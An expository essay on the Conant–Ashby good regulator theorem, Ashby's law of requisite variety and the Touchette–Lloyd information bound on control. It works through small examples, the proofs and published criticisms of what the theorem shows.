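# Does good control require a model? The Conant–Ashby good regulator theorem and the Touchette–Lloyd limit

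## Regulation and how to measure success and information

A regulator is anything that acts on a system to hold some result steady. Examples include thermostats, automatic pilots, and the reflexes that keep an animal's blood at a constant temperature. Engineers often begin designing a regulator by building a model of the system, and brain researchers have often suggested that brains model their surroundings in a similar way. Since the 1950s, researchers have studied mathematically whether a regulator needs any information about the system it steadies.

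Four people matter most in that literature. W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, wrote the 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" with Ashby. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2000 when they published a limit on how much a controller can reduce a system's disorder for each bit of information it has.

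"Knowing about a system" can mean having information about its present state or having a model of how it works. A motorist who sees a red light has information about the present state of the traffic lights, even if she doesn't know what comes next. An engineer who knows the order and duration of the signals has a model of the lights, even if he doesn't know what they show now. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, describes model-making in the ordinary sense as reconstructing a system's variables, parameters or structure from some information about them. This involves more than observing the system's present state, so proving that a regulator needs information about that state does not prove that it needs a model.

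### Blind and sighted regulators

A single round of regulation involves three variables. The state S is the condition of the system before the regulator acts, the action R is what the regulator does, and the outcome Z is what the two produce together. Mathematically, a regulator is just the set of probabilities p(R|S) of each action given each state.

A regulator is blind if its action R is independent of the state S, so that p(R|S) = p(R), and sighted if its action varies with the state. Earplugs are blind, because they sit in the ear the same way whether a train carriage is silent or full of schoolchildren. Noise-cancelling headphones are sighted, because they pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted wave against it. Control engineers call blind regulation open-loop control and sighted regulation closed-loop control. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic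 approach to the study of control systems*, give the throttle and the hand brake as examples of open-loop control. A blind regulator may also choose its action by tossing a coin, provided the coin toss is independent of S.

A regulator can work well without observing the disturbances it faces. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) compares a tortoise with a fencer who wears no armour, both of whom may come through unharmed. The tortoise's shell reduces all sorts of bites and blows to a negligible disturbance of the tissues inside, while the fencer has to watch his opponent closely.

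The thermostat, a common example, does not fit this scheme neatly. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) describes a thermostat that measures fluctuations in the outside temperature. A commenter objected that an ordinary room thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome, not the disturbance. Harwood replied that time can be divided into steps, so that the room's temperature at one step helps determine the action that shapes the next. The commenter was not persuaded, because a thermostat runs continuously and has no natural step. Ashby had recognised the difficulty in 1956, when he observed that his thermostatic water-bath gets no information about a cold flask until the water has begun to cool. The scheme can still describe such a device if S is the temperature now and Z is the temperature a moment later, but this simplifies a continuous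 loop.

### Entropy and mutual information

To compare regulators we need a number for how unsettled the outcome is. The usual choice is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced for the study of communication:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and the unit is the bit. An outcome that is certain has entropy 0. A fair coin has 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, the most that four outcomes can have. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* has a worked case with traffic lights whose four signals last 25, 5, 25 and 5 seconds. A motorist who arrives at a random moment faces about 1.65 bits of uncertainty. (Ashby, who rounded the probabilities first, got 1.63.)

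Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the state and the action it is

I(S;R) = H(S) − H(S|R)

where H(S|R) is the uncertainty about the state that remains, on average, once someone has seen the action. Suppose S is a fair coin and R is a call of "heads" or "tails" by an observer who is wrong one time in ten, whichever way the coin falls. Before the call there is 1 bit of uncertainty, after it there are 0.47 bits, and the call therefore carries 0.53 bits about the coin. The quantity is symmetric, so H(R) − H(R|S) gives the same number. It is zero exactly when S and R are independent, which gives a second definition of a blind regulator: one for which I(S;R) = 0.

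Mutual information measures only the statistical dependence between the regulator's action and the system's state. Two regulators with the same p(R|S) therefore get the same score, even if one computes its action from a detailed simulation of the system and the other follows a lookup table that somebody else wrote.

### Why low entropy counts as success

Ashby argues that a regulator should be judged by how steady its results are. He starts with the example of a man choosing between two water-baths, who tests both for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The man should buy the one whose record gives no information about the heat or cold that reached it. Similarly, a person in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like. On this view, a good regulator blocks variation in the disturbances from reaching whatever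 it protects.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered judging regulation by whether the outcome always falls within a set of good outcomes, whether its root-mean-square size is small, or whether its entropy is small. They chose entropy, defining successful regulation as making H(Z) minimal, because entropy still applies when one can classify outcomes but not measure them, as with the species of fish caught in a trawl. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, instead use the reduction in entropy, H(S) − H(Z). For a given distribution of starting states, the two scores rank regulators identically.

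Neither score measures whether the outcome is any good. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350°F. Its outcome entropy is close to zero, although the room is too hot to live in. Entropy also ignores the size of errors. A heater that is always a tenth of a degree off, above or below the target with equal chance, has an outcome entropy of 1 bit. A heater that is exactly right 99% of the time and 40 degrees too hot the other 1% has a lower entropy, about 0.08 bits, and so scores better.

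Ashby thought good regulation required more than steadiness. A thermostat had to hold the temperature within close limits, and those limits had to be the desired ones. Throughout the book he assumed that somebody or something else had already set the goal, for example that a cat must keep itself dry and a fish must keep itself wet. A system can also be steady while parts of it move. A searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide arc while the angle between beam and aircraft stays at zero, so the sensible choice of Z is that angle.

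Entropy is a poor measure for recommending a particular regulator, but a reasonable one for proving what regulators cannot do. A regulator that always hits a single target has H(Z) = 0, so a proof that H(Z) cannot reach zero is also a proof that no such regulator exists. Touchette and Lloyd make a similar but more modest claim that control takes more than limiting entropy, though the ability to limit it "is a prerequisite to control".

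### The four-state example

Most of the argument uses a small example. The state S is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The action R is one of the same four numbers, and the outcome is Z = S − R modulo 4, so counting wraps round and −1 becomes 3. The table gives the outcome for every combination of S and R.

| | R = 0 | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S = 0** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
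| **S = 1** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| **S = 2** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **S = 3** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The state begins with 2 bits of entropy. A blind regulator that always plays 0 leaves Z equal to S, so the outcome also has 2 bits. No other blind regulator does better, because every column contains each outcome once, and any fixed action therefore leaves the four outcomes equally likely. Choosing among the actions at random mixes these uniform distributions, so the outcomes remain equally likely.

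A regulator with a crude sensor can only distinguish {0, 1} from {2, 3}. It plays 0 for the lower pair and 2 for the upper pair, so the outcomes for the four states are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and H(Z) is 1 bit. The action narrows the state down from four possibilities to two, so I(S;R) is also 1 bit. A regulator with a perfect sensor can copy the state, R = S. The outcome is then always 0, so H(Z) is 0, and the action carries the full 2 bits about the state.

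A regulator can act on information about the state without reducing the entropy of the outcome. Suppose the crude sensor registers whether S is even or odd, and the regulator plays 0 for even and 2 for odd. The action again carries 1 bit about the state, but the outcomes for states 0 to 3 are 0, 3, 2 and 1, so the entropy is still 2 bits. If the regulator played 1 for odd instead, the outcomes would be 0, 0, 2 and 2, with an entropy of 1 bit. Low entropy does not guarantee the right outcome either, as with the 350°F thermostat. The rule "copy the state and add 1" produces outcome 3 every time, so the entropy is zero, but the regulator always misses if the target is 0.

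### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's main result on regulation, the law of requisite variety, predates the 1970 theorem by fourteen years and concerns tables like the one above. He presented it as a game in which an opponent picks a row, the regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome. Ashby first considered only tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice. In such a table, a regulator that always picks the same column allows as many different outcomes as there are rows.

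Suppose the regulator in the four-state example has only the responses 0 and 2. Each response turns at most one state into any given outcome, because no column repeats an entry. Two responses can therefore bring at most two states to the same outcome, so the four states must lead to at least two outcomes. The regulator with the crude sensor already achieves this minimum. A better sensor would not help, because bringing all four states to a single outcome requires four responses.

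In general, the number of different outcomes cannot fall below the number of states divided by the number of responses. Ashby called such counts "variety" and usually took their logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. Here, 2 bits of variety in the state minus 1 bit in the responses leaves at least 1 bit in the outcome. Ashby's slogan was "only variety can destroy variety". In some tables, the smallest number of outcomes the regulator can achieve is well above this bound. For example, if the columns have no outcomes in common, a second response does not help the regulator reduce the number of outcomes.

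The version in entropies covers states that are not equally likely and regulators that act partly at random. In place of the ban on repeated entries, Ashby assumed that once the action is fixed the outcome is at least as uncertain as the state, H(Z|R) ≥ H(S|R). The rest is bookkeeping. The joint entropy of S and R can be split in two ways:

H(S) + H(R|S) = H(R) + H(S|R)

By the assumption, the right-hand side is no greater than H(R) + H(Z|R). That sum is the joint entropy of R and Z, which never exceeds H(R) + H(Z). Cancelling and rearranging gives

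H(Z) ≥ H(S) + H(R|S) − H(R)

The floor is lowest when the state completely determines the action, so that H(R|S) = 0. It then equals H(S) − H(R), as before.

The slogan neglects the term H(R|S), but a regulator's variety helps only if it depends on the state. A regulator that picks one of the four actions at random has H(R) = 2 bits, but H(R|S) is also 2 bits, so the lower bound on H(Z) is still H(S). Since H(R) − H(R|S) is the mutual information I(S;R), Ashby's inequality can be written as H(Z) ≥ H(S) − I(S;R), which is a statement about information. Ashby made this connection in words, stating that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, an insect has an optic nerve of a hundred fibres, each carrying twenty bits a second, and faces ten independent dangers, each either present or absent in any second. The dangers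 amount to at most 10 bits a second and the nerve can carry 2,000, so the nerve's capacity would not explain the insect's death.

The law follows from arithmetic, and Ashby was clear that it "owes nothing to experiment". No new device will overturn it. For the same reason it has no bearing on a real system until someone has established what the table is, and many real tables do repeat outcomes within a column. Ashby extended the law to cover them. If a single action can send up to k states to the same outcome, the floor drops by log₂ k bits. In the entropy version he wrote the allowance as K, and the lowest possible floor becomes

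H(Z) ≥ H(S) − K − H(R)

The four-state example shows the effect if Z records only whether S − R modulo 4 is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). Each column now contains each outcome twice, so k is 2 and K is 1 bit. A regulator that always plays 0 reduces the outcome's entropy to 1 bit without any information, because the table maps the four states onto two outcomes. A regulator that uses the crude sensor to choose between 0 and 2 removes the remaining bit.

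The entry *The Law of Requisite Variety* on the website Principia Cybernetica objects to the slogan "only variety can destroy variety" because variety can also fall spontaneously, through buffering. Its example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. This seems right as a criticism of the slogan, and the tortoise is an equally good example. But the objection doesn't apply to the inequality with K, which already has a term for this kind of buffering.

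## What Conant and Ashby proved in 1970

By 1970, engineers were modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banks. Conant and Ashby pointed out that nobody had shown such modelling to be necessary, so a sponsor could still call it a waste of time. In their abstract, they announced a proof that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", and that making a model is therefore necessary. They added as a corollary that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival.

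Conant and Ashby went further in their closing discussion, where they claimed that the theorem had changed model-making "from optional to compulsory" and founded a theoretical neurology. Hydraulic engineers know what a heart should do as a pump and can measure how well it does so. Conant and Ashby thought that students of regulation could now similarly measure how efficiently the brain models its surroundings.

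The theorem in the body of the paper is much more modest. Among the regulators that minimize H(Z), the simplest use a mapping h from S to R, a rule that assigns exactly one action to each state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

In most of mathematics an isomorphism is reversible, so one can recover the original from the copy, but the mapping h need not be reversible because it may send many states to the same action. Conant and Ashby started from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, at about a hundredth of full size, and moved by small steps to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains and a subway map on which only the connections are right. They found no natural boundary between models and everything else, and at least as many definitions of isomorphism as of model. They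 conceded that one might seem able to prove almost any claim, including their own title, by adjusting the definitions, and they settled on a definition that counts every mapping as a model.

### The assumptions and the proof

The proof needs four assumptions:

- The states occur with fixed probabilities p(S).
- The state and the action together determine the outcome, with no further chance involved.
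- The regulator can respond differently to every state, so its designer may choose any p(R|S).
- Success means making H(Z) as small as possible.

Conant and Ashby relaxed the first assumption a little. If p(S) drifts slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which p(S) is roughly constant, and the best h drifts with it. A small example shows why h depends on p(S). Suppose the regulator can steer state a to outcome 1 or outcome 2, while state b always leads to 1 and state c to 2. To keep the entropy low, the regulator should send a to outcome 1 if b is more common than c, and to outcome 2 if c is more common.

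Now take any optimal regulator, and suppose that in one particular state it sometimes plays r₁ and sometimes r₂, with different outcomes z₁ and z₂. Let a and b be the overall probabilities of z₁ and z₂, labelled so that a is at least as large as b. Shift a little probability Δ from r₂ to r₁ in that state. The probability of z₁ rises to a + Δ, the probability of z₂ falls to b − Δ, and no other outcome's probability changes. Differentiating the entropy gives

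dH(Z)/dΔ = log₂[(b − Δ)/(a + Δ)]

The fraction is below 1 for every positive Δ, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. This contradicts the assumption that the regulator was already optimal. So in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator ever plays lead to the same outcome.

Since those actions all have the same effect, the designer can keep one and drop the others without changing H(Z). Doing this for every state leaves exactly one action per state, which is a mapping from states to actions.

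The four-state example illustrates the first step. Suppose a regulator copies the state, except that in state 3 it chooses between actions 3 and 2 with equal probability. The outcome is 0 with probability 7/8 and 1 with probability 1/8, so H(Z) is 0.54 bits. If the regulator chooses action 3 with probability 3/4 in that state, the entropy drops to 0.34 bits. If it always chooses action 3 there, the entropy is zero.

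To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal regulators produce the same p(Z). This is false in the four-state example, where R = S and "copy the state and add 1" hold the outcome at different values. The false assumption doesn't affect the proof, because the argument considers only one optimal regulator at a time.

The four optimal regulators in that example are R = S and the three rules that copy the state and add a constant. All four are one-to-one, so anyone who sees the action can work out the state. The word "isomorphic" is fair here because each action in this particular table gives a different outcome for each state. The theorem itself doesn't guarantee that an optimal regulator is one-to-one.

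### Plugging the hole

Suppose we give the regulator a fifth action, "plug", which makes Z = 0 whatever S is. A regulator that always plugs has H(Z) = 0, the lowest possible value. It takes one action per state, so it is a mapping, and it is as simple as the theorem requires. Because its action is constant, I(S;R) is zero, meaning the action carries no information about S. Yet by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the four-state system, and equally of any other system.

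Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives a similar case from golf. The green slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole if the putter is at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator and a function of the hole's location, but nobody would call it a model of that location.

The copying rule R = S is still optimal once the plug is available. Conant and Ashby's test of simplicity doesn't distinguish between copying and plugging, because neither involves randomness. If "simplest" meant using the fewest different actions, plugging would be simpler than copying.

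Now suppose that two plugs, A and B, have identical effects, and that a regulator tosses a coin to choose between them. The outcome is always 0, so this regulator is optimal. But it isn't a mapping, because the same state can get plug A one time and plug B another. This good regulator isn't a model even in the paper's very weak sense, so the word "every" in the title is wrong. Conant and Ashby nearly said so themselves in a comment after the proof, where they acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models but added that those "are all unnecessarily complex". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, also object that the theorem covers only some good regulators.

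"Simplest" therefore means only that the regulator doesn't randomize, or in symbols, H(R|S) = 0. The main content of the theorem is that randomizing never helps a regulator that can see the state. Given that result, the simplest optimal regulators are mappings almost by definition. Thobani also doubts that a regulator without randomness is simpler in any sense an engineer would care about, since removing the noise from a device may take more work than leaving it in.

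### Determinism and reconstruction

The paper circulated for decades before anyone published much criticism of the proof. In a 2016 blog post, the mathematical physicist John Baez said he had gotten stuck on it. He complained that Conant and Ashby used basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly stated their hypotheses and conclusion, and he offered his own guess at the theorem's core.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. On his reading, an optimal regulator without needless noise behaves as if it worked out the system's state and then chose its action from that, but it does not follow that anything inside the regulator works out the state. His example is a regulator that returns its input, S, however complicated the system is. In the four-state example,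 that regulator could be a length of wire.

This objection refutes the abstract, because the proof concerns only p(R|S), which does not depend on how the regulator arrives at its action. Harwood, who wrote his explainer to make the theorem accessible, agreed with a surprised reader that it "has nothing to do with modelling".

Virgo and colleagues distinguish being a model from having one. For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is a model if its behaviour is a coarse-grained image of the system's behaviour. Most people who cite the theorem want the regulator to have a model, meaning something inside it that stands for the system. Among the examples Thobani collects, Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada cited the theorem in 2013 as proof that a brain needs internal models, meaning representations it can use to form expectations and simulate possible futures. In 2020 Atkeson cited it, in a paper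 of advice to new robotics graduate students, as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. Brains and robots may well need such models, but the theorem is no evidence that they do, because a plug can satisfy it.

### Steady outcomes and good outcomes

Conant and Ashby began their discussion of regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The hunter regulates well if the shot hits the bird however it flies and however the wind blows. Their theorem requires only that the entropy of the outcomes be minimal, not that the shot hit the bird.

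A commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gave an example of what can go wrong when regulators are judged by the entropy of their outcomes. In a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish, a regulator can either clean or do nothing. If it cleans, but bad luck makes it fail one time in four, its outcomes have 0.81 bits of entropy. If it does nothing, the streets are certain to be filthy, so the entropy is zero. By the theorem's standard, the regulator that does nothing is therefore the "good regulator" and a model of the city.

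The example still works if we assume that S and R determine the outcome, which the commenter wondered about. We can count the luck as part of the state and let the regulator see it in advance, and doing nothing still gives the lowest entropy.

One reply was that "good" in this paper means good at keeping the outcome regular. Conant and Ashby never claimed that minimal entropy was the same as getting what one wants. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but a weaker defence of the title, which most readers will take literally. Thobani reports a better defence from a reviewer, who suggested that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part of regulation is confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where to put the range is a matter of choice. This is true in the four-state example, where adding a constant to the action moves the outcome to any target. It is false in the city example,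 because no available policy makes the streets reliably clean.

Wentworth replied that one can turn a problem about utility into a problem about entropy. If the utilities U(z) of the outcomes z have an upper limit, subtracting a constant makes them all negative. One can then attach coin flips with a total of −U(z) bits of entropy to each outcome, so that an outcome with utility −3 comes with three fair coins. A biased coin can supply any fraction of a bit. Worse outcomes now bring more randomness, so a regulator that minimises the entropy of the final result Z′ should be pushed towards better ones.

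Another commenter found a gap in this. If Z′ records both the outcome and the coins, its entropy has two parts:

H(Z′) = H(Z) + H(Z′|Z)

The coins account only for H(Z′|Z), and the regulator still pays for any uncertainty about the outcome itself. Suppose that one policy leads to either of two outcomes with equal chance, each with utility −1, and another always leads to an outcome with utility −1.5. The first policy has the higher expected utility, but it scores 2 bits and the second scores 1.5. The commenter's correction, in its simplest form, is to give outcome z coins with entropy

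k − U(z) + log₂ p(z)

where k is a constant. Averaged over the outcomes, the last term is −H(Z), which cancels the unwanted part and leaves H(Z′) equal to k minus the expected utility. The price is that an outcome's coins now depend on how often the regulator brings that outcome about, which the commenter found a bit weird. The constant k must also be large enough to keep the entropy of the coins from going negative, and the rarer an outcome is, the larger k has to be.

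The opposite conversion is easier. If we set U(z) = log₂ p(z), maximising expected utility is the same as minimising H(Z).

Entropy is less arbitrary as a target than the rubbish example suggests. But the conversion doesn't repair the 1970 theorem, as Wentworth granted. S and R no longer determine the outcome once coins help to decide it. The coins could be counted as part of S, but Conant and Ashby's regulator observes all of S, so it would know in advance how the coins will land.

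### Regulation by cause and by error

The assumption that the regulator sees S is strong. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth accuses Conant and Ashby of describing a regulator that responds to some input and then, without notice, proving a theorem about one that responds to the state itself. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood's 2025 sequel to his explainer, gives the example of a regulator that sees only some of the bits in a system's ten-bit state. The regulator with the crude sensor has the same limitation. It can't adjust its action in state 0 without also adjusting it in state 1, so the step of the proof that shifts probability within a single state doesn't work for it.

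Conant and Ashby discussed where a regulator gets its information. A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance directly, while an error-controlled regulator detects it only through its effect on the system. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat when the blood cools, so the blood has to cool first. Yet if an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature there rises without falling beforehand, because nerves in the skin sense the cold and the body reacts before any error occurs. Conant and Ashby therefore regarded the brain centre's error-controlled reflex as only a reserve.

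Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because a regulator that needs an error to act on can never bring H(Z) to zero. A commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* took nearly the opposite view. To heat a house without sensing the room's temperature, a regulator would have to allow for the weather, the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater and every person or pet in the room, and its designer would still need a thermometer to calibrate it. The same commenter pointed to a precision temperature controller that senses only the temperature it controls. It uses PID control, a standard method that sets the correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The two positions are compatible, because error control always leaves some error, but in a well-built device that error can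 be too small to matter.

Commenting on the theorem, Conant and Ashby claimed that it applies to both kinds of regulation, because the regulator's inputs don't appear in the proof. For error control, this works only if S is something the regulator already senses, such as the room's current temperature for a thermostat. The theorem then implies that the best heating rule is a function of the room's temperature, which is how thermostats already work.

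### What defenders find in it

Conant and Ashby drew one practical lesson that still holds. A designer looking for the best regulator can search only among mappings from states to actions and ignore every policy that involves chance. In the four-state example, that leaves 4⁴ = 256 rules to check instead of infinitely many policies. This helps less with larger systems, since ten-bit states and four actions still leave 4¹⁰²⁴ rules.

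Someone still has to find the right rule, and a model of the system would obviously help. Conant and Ashby allowed that the "model" might have developed as the regulator improved, without anyone setting out to build it. That is a reasonable view of both brains and thermostats, but it also means that trial and error could find the best h without anyone or anything representing how the system works.

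James Crutchfield wrote the introduction when the Santa Fe Institute reprinted the paper among its foundational papers in complexity science. In *Requisite Complexity*, he rereads it in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computation, and describes current research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics. His argument supports the paper's historical importance and the question it asked more than its proof. The curator who featured Harwood's explainer was surprised that so much work relies on such a limited theorem, and guessed that people assume its spirit is valid and that later modifications such as Wentworth's save it.

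## Touchette and Lloyd's limit on control without information

Touchette and Lloyd allowed for actions like the plug, which need no information about the state, by subtracting whatever a regulator could have achieved blind. Their bound holds for every regulator:

H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R)

The left-hand side is the entropy reduction. B, the blind maximum, is the largest entropy reduction that any blind regulator can achieve from any starting distribution of the state. Each bit of information about the state can add at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond B. Touchette and Lloyd therefore described feedback control as "essentially a zero sum game".

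The blind maximum, B, depends on the system and the available actions, and is the same for every regulator. Finding it requires considering only regulators that always take the same action, because choosing among actions at random mixes their outcome distributions, and a mixture never has lower entropy than its lowest-entropy component. B is zero if every action only rearranges the states, and positive if some action merges several states into one outcome. It can be negative because Touchette and Lloyd, unlike Conant and Ashby, allowed the outcome to depend partly on chance. When every action adds noise, a regulator needs information even to keep the entropy from rising.

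### The proof

In 2000 Touchette and Lloyd proved the bound by treating the system, the controller and their surroundings as one closed physical system whose total entropy stays constant. Their 2004 proof uses only probability theory.

Suppose the regulator plays a particular action r. Anyone who sees this can work out the posterior, the probabilities of the possible states given that the regulator played r. With the action settled, the outcomes are distributed exactly as if a blind regulator always played r and the state had started from that posterior. No blind regulator can remove more than B bits from any start, so

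H(S|R = r) − H(Z|R = r) ≤ B

The same is true of every action. Averaging over the actions, weighted by how often the regulator plays each one, gives

H(S|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ B

Someone who doesn't see the action is at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who does, so H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R). It follows that H(Z) ≥ H(S|R) − B, and therefore

H(S) − H(Z) ≤ H(S) − H(S|R) + B = I(S;R) + B

In the four-state example, each action only rearranges the states, so B is zero. Both regulators reach the limit. The one with the perfect sensor gets 2 bits of information and removes 2 bits of entropy, and the one whose crude sensor separates {0, 1} from {2, 3} gets 1 bit and removes 1 bit.

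The regulator that plays 0 for even states and 2 for odd ones has 1 bit of information but removes no entropy. Action 0 leads to outcomes 0 and 2, and action 2 leads to outcomes 1 and 3. The outcome has 2 bits of entropy overall, but only 1 bit once the action is known. The bit is lost in the last step of the proof, where H(Z) exceeds H(Z|R). The regulator that separates {0, 1} from {2, 3} loses nothing in that step, because it produces outcomes 0 and 1 equally often whichever action it takes.

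### What a noisy sensor is worth

Touchette and Lloyd return several times to a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can leave the state alone (R = 0) or flip it (R = 1). Neither action merges the states, so B is zero. A controller that sets R equal to the state flips every 1 and leaves every 0, so the outcome is always 0.

Now suppose the sensor errs 10% of the time, whatever the state, and the controller copies the reading. The outcome is 1 exactly when the sensor errs, so H(Z) is 0.47 bits. If the two states start out equally likely, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. The reduction is 0.53 bits, and the action carries 0.53 bits of information about the state, so the controller wastes nothing. (A sensor that is always wrong would be as good as a perfect one, since the outcome would then always be 1.)

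If the state is 1 only 10% of the time, the same sensor is useless. The entropy starts and ends at 0.47 bits, although the action still carries 0.21 bits about the state. A true 1 read correctly and a 0 misread as 1 each make up 9% of cases, so flipping on a reading of 1 spoils as many states as it corrects. No other rule for using the readings would help. After a reading of 1, the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and flipping it doesn't change those odds. Information is therefore necessary but not sufficient for going beyond the blind maximum.

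In other cases a regulator wastes information. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that tries to bring a continuous quantity to zero by subtracting a noisy reading of it. Suppose the quantity and the sensor's noise are normally distributed with the same variance. The reading then carries half a bit of information about the quantity. Subtracting the whole reading replaces the original variation with equally large noise, so the entropy doesn't fall. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance and lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most the bound allows. In general, the best fraction to subtract is the variance of the quantity divided by the variance of the reading.

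Touchette and Lloyd also simulated the logistic map, a chaotic system in which blind action only lets disorder grow. A feedback controller with a coarse sensor came close to the bound without exceeding it. The same bound applies to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that extracts work from a gas by watching its molecules. It limits the demon to at most k_B T ln 2 of extra heat per bit of information, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant.

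### Why the blind maximum covers every starting distribution

The inequality would be false if it compared a sighted regulator with the best blind regulator for the same starting distribution. In one counterexample, the state is again 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the regulator tries to guess it. A correct guess gives outcome 0, and a wrong one gives 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance. The state is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so it starts with 1 bit of entropy.

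A sighted regulator always guesses correctly, so the outcome is always 0. It uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. A blind regulator that always guesses 1 is right half the time and leaves the outcome with 1.79 bits of entropy. Always guessing 0 would leave only 1.58 bits, even though the guess is certain to be wrong, because the outcome would then have only three possible values. So even the best blind choice raises the entropy by 0.58 bits. If B were −0.58, the bound would limit the sighted regulator to a reduction of 0.42 bits, but it achieves a reduction of 1 bit.

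The proof needs B to cover the posteriors as well as the original start. Once the sighted regulator has guessed 1, the state is certainly 1, and a blind regulator that always guessed 1 from that start would keep the entropy at zero. The true blind maximum in this game is zero, and the sighted regulator reaches the limit exactly. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem by Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood of Dovetail Research, makes the same point with a larger guessing game. Altair and Harwood say it took them a long time to appreciate how Touchette and Lloyd define the blind maximum.

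*Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) makes this mistake by stating the bound in the same-start form, in which the outcome entropy of the best blind regulator minus that of the sighted one is at most I(S;R). This bound holds for systems in which an action only shifts the outcome by a fixed amount, but it fails in the guessing game, where the difference is 1.58 bits and the information is 1 bit. Touchette and Lloyd's measure of efficiency has a similar problem. They divide the sighted regulator's advantage over blind control by I(S;R) and treat 1 as the highest possible score, but the sighted guesser scores 1.58 when compared with the best blind choice from the same start.

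The choice also matters over several rounds, when each outcome becomes the next state. Because Touchette and Lloyd's B covers every start, one can apply the bound to each round and add up the results, if each outcome depends only on the latest state and action. The same-start version doesn't add up this way. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* calls its multi-step form "very weak", because it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the inequality.

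### Ashby's law as a special case

The law of requisite variety follows from the bound. Suppose, as Conant and Ashby did, that the state and the action together determine the outcome. Let k be the largest number of states that any single action sends to the same outcome. Under a fixed action, each outcome leaves at most k possible states, so the action removes at most log₂ k bits of entropy. It removes exactly that much when the state is equally likely to be any of k states that the action sends to the same outcome, so the blind maximum is log₂ k.

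Now suppose that the regulator is a mapping, R = h(S), like the simplest optimal regulators in the 1970 theorem. The state then settles the action, so H(R|S) is zero and

I(S;R) = H(R) − H(R|S) = H(R)

Putting both results into the bound gives

H(Z) ≥ H(S) − H(R) − log₂ k

This is Ashby's law in its entropy form, with log₂ k as the allowance K for actions that merge states. Touchette and Lloyd cite Ashby's 1956 book for its picture of controllers as users of information, but they don't mention the law. Ashby started by assuming that H(Z|R) ≥ H(S|R). Touchette and Lloyd use the properties of the actions to derive a result that reduces to this inequality when B is zero, in the second step of their proof. Their version also covers actions with uncertain effects.

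The bound also supplies some of what Conant and Ashby promised in their abstract. If B is zero and a regulator holds the outcome at a single value, so that H(Z) is zero, then I(S;R) must be at least H(S). That is also its maximum, so anyone who sees the action can work out the state. This holds for every perfect regulator of such a system, including ones that choose at random among several suitable actions. Conant and Ashby had no such condition on B, which is why a plug can satisfy their theorem.

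The 1970 theorem applies only to the best regulators. Suppose a regulator in the four-state example copies the state but, one time in a thousand, picks an action at random. It isn't optimal, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the bound does. Its outcome has an entropy of about 0.01 bits, so its action must carry at least 1.99 bits about the state. However, the bound doesn't identify the best regulator or guarantee that any regulator reaches the limit.

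### Inferring information from performance

One can rearrange the bound to give the least information that a regulator must have:

I(S;R) ≥ H(S) − H(Z) − B

An observer who knows B can use this by recording only the states before and after the regulator acts, without opening it or watching what it does.

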